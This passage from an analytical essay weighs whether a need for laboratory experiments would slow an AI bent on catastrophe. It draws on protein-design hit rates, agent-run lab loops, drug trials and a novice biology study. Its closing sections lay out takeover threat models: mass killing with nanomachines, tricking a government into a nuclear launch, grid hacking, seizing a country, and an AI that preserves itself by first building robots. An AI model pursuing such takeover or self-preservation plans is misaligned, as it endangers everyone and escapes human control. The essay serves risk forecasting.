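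Step 2 is too strong. Engineers build bridges from calculations, without a trial bridge, because they know how steel behaves under load. Testing becomes hard to avoid when a design goes beyond what existing models describe well.

### Could an AI get it right the first time?

In *Contra EY*, a LessWrong post from June 2022, Nikita Sokolsky applied the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails orders to companies that make biological molecules and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds tiny self-copying machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Sokolsky objected that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that the AI could do all this with little trial and error.

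Sokolsky compared the plan with inventions that had little earlier work to draw on. The Wright brothers needed four years to build their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Moderna produced its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, but only because of those decades of earlier work. He predicted that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers.

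Historical intervals like these are a poor measure of how long the work has to take. Sokolsky counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the bomb followed in under seven years. One commenter suggested counting from when people began to work on a problem deliberately. The commenter also thought an AI could build its designs from parts whose behaviour it could predict well, even if that made the designs more complicated.

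Sokolsky has better evidence about manufacturing. He quotes a reader who points out that no factory runs entirely without people, and that even a highly automated one needs physical changes before it can make a different product. Making a computer chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks in a factory that already has the right machines. An AI might shorten that, but it would have to design and install new machines first.

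Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection on their book's website, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They grant that very fast thinkers would still have to wait for results, as Amdahl's law implies, but they argue that a clever experimenter can reduce the waiting by finding answers in existing data, replacing a slow test with a faster one, running many rough tests at once, or building a device that works whichever theory turns out to be right. They say engineers took the last approach with GPS satellites, which carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods.

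Their main example of thought replacing experiment is general relativity. They say that astronomers took eight years to test Einstein's theory on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein had predicted only about half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure in 1915, when he completed the theory, without any eclipse measurements. Reasoning found the error, but anyone who had acted on the 1911 prediction would have been wrong by a factor of two. A physicist can wait and revise a number, but an attacker may get no second chance if a secret weapon fails.

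Neither side has calculated how long a particular technology would take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult nanotechnology or new weapons would be to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder assumed an economy that already had abundant robot labour, designed a simple solar power system for it, and found that the system could double in size in weeks.

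### How an imperfect model reduces the number of tests

An imperfect computer model can still avoid most of the testing. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 works, and nobody can tell which without a test. If each candidate has an independent chance *p* of working, finding the first success takes 1/*p* tests on average, or 10,000. Now suppose a model picks out promising candidates, and 1 in 100 of those works. The *hit rate*, the share of tested candidates that work, is then 100 times higher, and the average falls to 100 tests.

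The chance of at least one success in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% sure of a success, a laboratory needs about 3/*p* tests, or 30,000 without the model and 300 with it.

The imperfect model in this example is wrong 99 times out of 100, yet it saves 9,900 tests on average. A perfect model would save only 99 more. La Forte is right that an imperfect model's output needs testing, but there may be few enough tests for one laboratory to finish in two weeks.

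### Hit rates in protein design

Protein designers have measured gains of this size. They often try to make a *binder*, a molecule that sticks to a chosen target protein, because many drugs work this way. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, older computer methods generally had success rates below 1% or below 0.01%, depending on the target.

Antibodies, the binders that the immune system makes, are among the harder molecules to design. In Pharma Focus Europe's *Chai Discovery Unveils Chai-2 Breakthrough* (2025), the company Chai Discovery says earlier hit rates for antibodies were below 0.1%. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), a preprint about the company's Chai-2 model, reports a hit rate of 16%. Chai-2 designed up to 20 antibodies or smaller relatives of antibodies for each of 52 targets, and the work took less than two weeks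 from design to laboratory results. All of these figures come from the model's developer.

Other groups have since reported high rates too. *BoltzGen* describes tests on nine targets unlike any protein that scientists had seen bound to another. *ProteoCraft* (2026) gives results for two targets of medical interest. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) reports on GM2A, a protein that none of the 30 designs in an earlier campaign had bound.

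| Source | Target | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* | 52 proteins | Up to 20 for each | At least one binder for half of the targets |
| *BoltzGen* | 9 unfamiliar proteins | Up to 15 for each | Strong binders for about two-thirds of the targets |
| *ProteoCraft* | PD-L1 | 35 | 29 bound |
| *ProteoCraft* | IFNAR2 | 9 | 4 bound |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* | GM2A | 89 | 6 bound fairly strongly |

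The rates are not strictly comparable, since each group chose its own targets and definition of success. The nine IFNAR2 designs also exclude any that the laboratory could not produce in sufficient quantity.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between targets. Chai-2's designs bound 16% of the time on average, but for half of the targets, none of the 20 designs bound. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would include at least one binder 97% of the time. The successes must have clustered on the easier targets, and a lab might need many more designs or a different method for the others.

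A change in the type of molecule can have the same effect. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports how outside users applied BindCraft, a program for designing small proteins, to shorter chains called peptides. They got good binders at two of four sites. But their peptides for the site where PD-L1 meets its partner showed no detectable binding, although *ProteoCraft*'s small proteins did well on PD-L1. Users cannot always tell in advance when a task falls outside what a model's data cover, so they have to test the designs.

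### Letting results correct the design

Laboratory results can also improve the next batch of designs. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Google three rounds to design short strands of DNA that bind to a protein. In each round the agents proposed about 1,000 candidates, a laboratory made and tested them, and the agents studied the results. A round took about ten days and cost about $3 per candidate.

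For thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, the hit rate among new designs rose from 0% to 26% and then to 42%. For myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, it fell from 10% to 4% in the second round because of a mistake, then rose to 34%. Of 89 strands that stuck to myoglobin, 72 also stuck to other proteins. An agent worked out from the measurements that nearly all of those 72 shared one kind of fold, and in the third round the agents mostly used other folds.

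Cutts and colleagues also checked whether software could have replaced the laboratory. They scored the third round of myoglobin candidates with 12 computer measures and found that ten predicted binding about as well as chance, or worse. The other two measured only how firmly a strand folds, whatever its target. The critics are right that simulation could not replace experiment here. But the agents still made rapid progress without accurate simulation, just as a person can balance a broom without being able to predict its fall.

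The results were also modest in that strands the agents invented from scratch bound thrombin only weakly when the laboratory tested them individually. The strands that bound strongly were improved versions of designs from the scientific literature.

An automated laboratory's speed is of limited use if its results can't be trusted. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic system had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. They thought the software's analysis of the measurements was wrong, and that many of the products were known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than in the software's models.

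### Steps that cannot run side by side

A better hit rate reduces the number of tests but not the time each test takes. A laboratory can finish 100 ten-day tests in ten days if it runs them all at once, but it needs 1,000 days if each test depends on the result of the one before. Waiting for experiments slows AI research for the same reason.

The length of a round depends on the material. Cutts and colleagues estimate that a round takes three to six weeks for proteins, because cells have to make them first. Ten rounds in a row would take seven months to more than a year, even if the AI did its part instantly.

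Drug development shows how little a faster start can matter. According to *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Insilico Medicine finished the early discovery work on its lung drug rentosertib in 18 months and had to test only 78 molecules. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in its final-stage trial. The trial will follow 320 people for a year each, and its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives the usual development time for a drug as up to 15 years.

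Better design may not prevent failures in these trials either. Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but that this advantage might not last. A molecule can bind its target as intended and still not treat the disease if biologists chose the wrong target. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, US regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026. People also dispute which drugs count as AI-discovered. The candidate closest to approval, a psoriasis drug called zasocitinib, came from physics-based simulation combined with machine learning, and a senior executive at the company that discovered it rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

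This comparison applies only partly to dangerous technology. Clinical trials are slow partly because researchers must protect patients and satisfy regulators, and someone who wanted to cause harm would ignore both. Trials can also go faster under pressure. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But some delays are unavoidable. Doctors can't find out what a drug does over a year in less than a year, and concrete takes time to set.

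Large-scale experiments also need buildings and machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that progress in some technologies might not speed up until robots begin building more robots and factories, because until then there would be too little equipment for experiments. An AI that needed such an expansion could hardly keep it secret, but it might not have to if companies and governments wanted the products and built the factories willingly.

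### Advice and practical skill

Until robots can do most laboratory work, an AI needs people to do it, and inexperienced people may not be good enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on a series of tasks that models part of the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use both the internet and leading language models, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

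Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The success rates were too close, and successes too rare, to show whether AI helped or hindered. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show movements that are hard to describe.

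This is good evidence that written advice does not replace practical skill, but the models date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. The participants were beginners working alone, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI could do for a trained scientist or a well-funded team. An AI with money could also hire experts. The researchers sent their GM2A designs to a commercial laboratory, which made and tested the molecules. Such a company can inspect an order and refuse it, which gives people a chance to stop a dangerous project if they recognise the danger.

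### Which catastrophes need new technology?

The need for experiments can delay only plans that depend on new physical technology. An AI can write a new program and test it on a computer within seconds, so it can run thousands of experiments without a laboratory when looking for software flaws.

| Catastrophe | New physical technology required |
|---|---|
| Tricking a government into launching nuclear weapons | None |
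| Shutting down power grids and hospitals by hacking | None |
| Seizing control of a country with human helpers | None |
| Running the economy without any people | Very large numbers of capable robots, and factories to build them |
| Killing everyone at once with microscopic machines | Machines that nobody has shown how to build |

A deliberately caused epidemic is harder to place. It might need less invention than microscopic machines would, but it would still take laboratory skill.

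In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky anticipated the scenarios that use existing means and replied that people can already carry them out, so an AI would at worst make them somewhat more likely for a while. He mentioned the Soviet officer who, in 1983, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. A commenter thought "somewhat" was far too weak, since a person can also calculate a million digits of pi by hand, but computers still made a big difference to that. How much more likely an AI would make these scenarios depends on how well it can deceive and hack, and on how many other people and machines are checking, and the need for laboratory experiments affects neither.

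Sokolsky's argument works better against the idea that an AI that wants to survive would suddenly kill everyone. He points out that even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, sailors and factory workers across several continents, and an AI's chips and electricity depend on far more. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them would soon stop running, so it would first have to spend years building those robots, probably with human permission. But an AI that seized power and kept people working would not need the robots, and one that people were using as a weapon, or that did not care about its own survival, would have no reason to wait for them.
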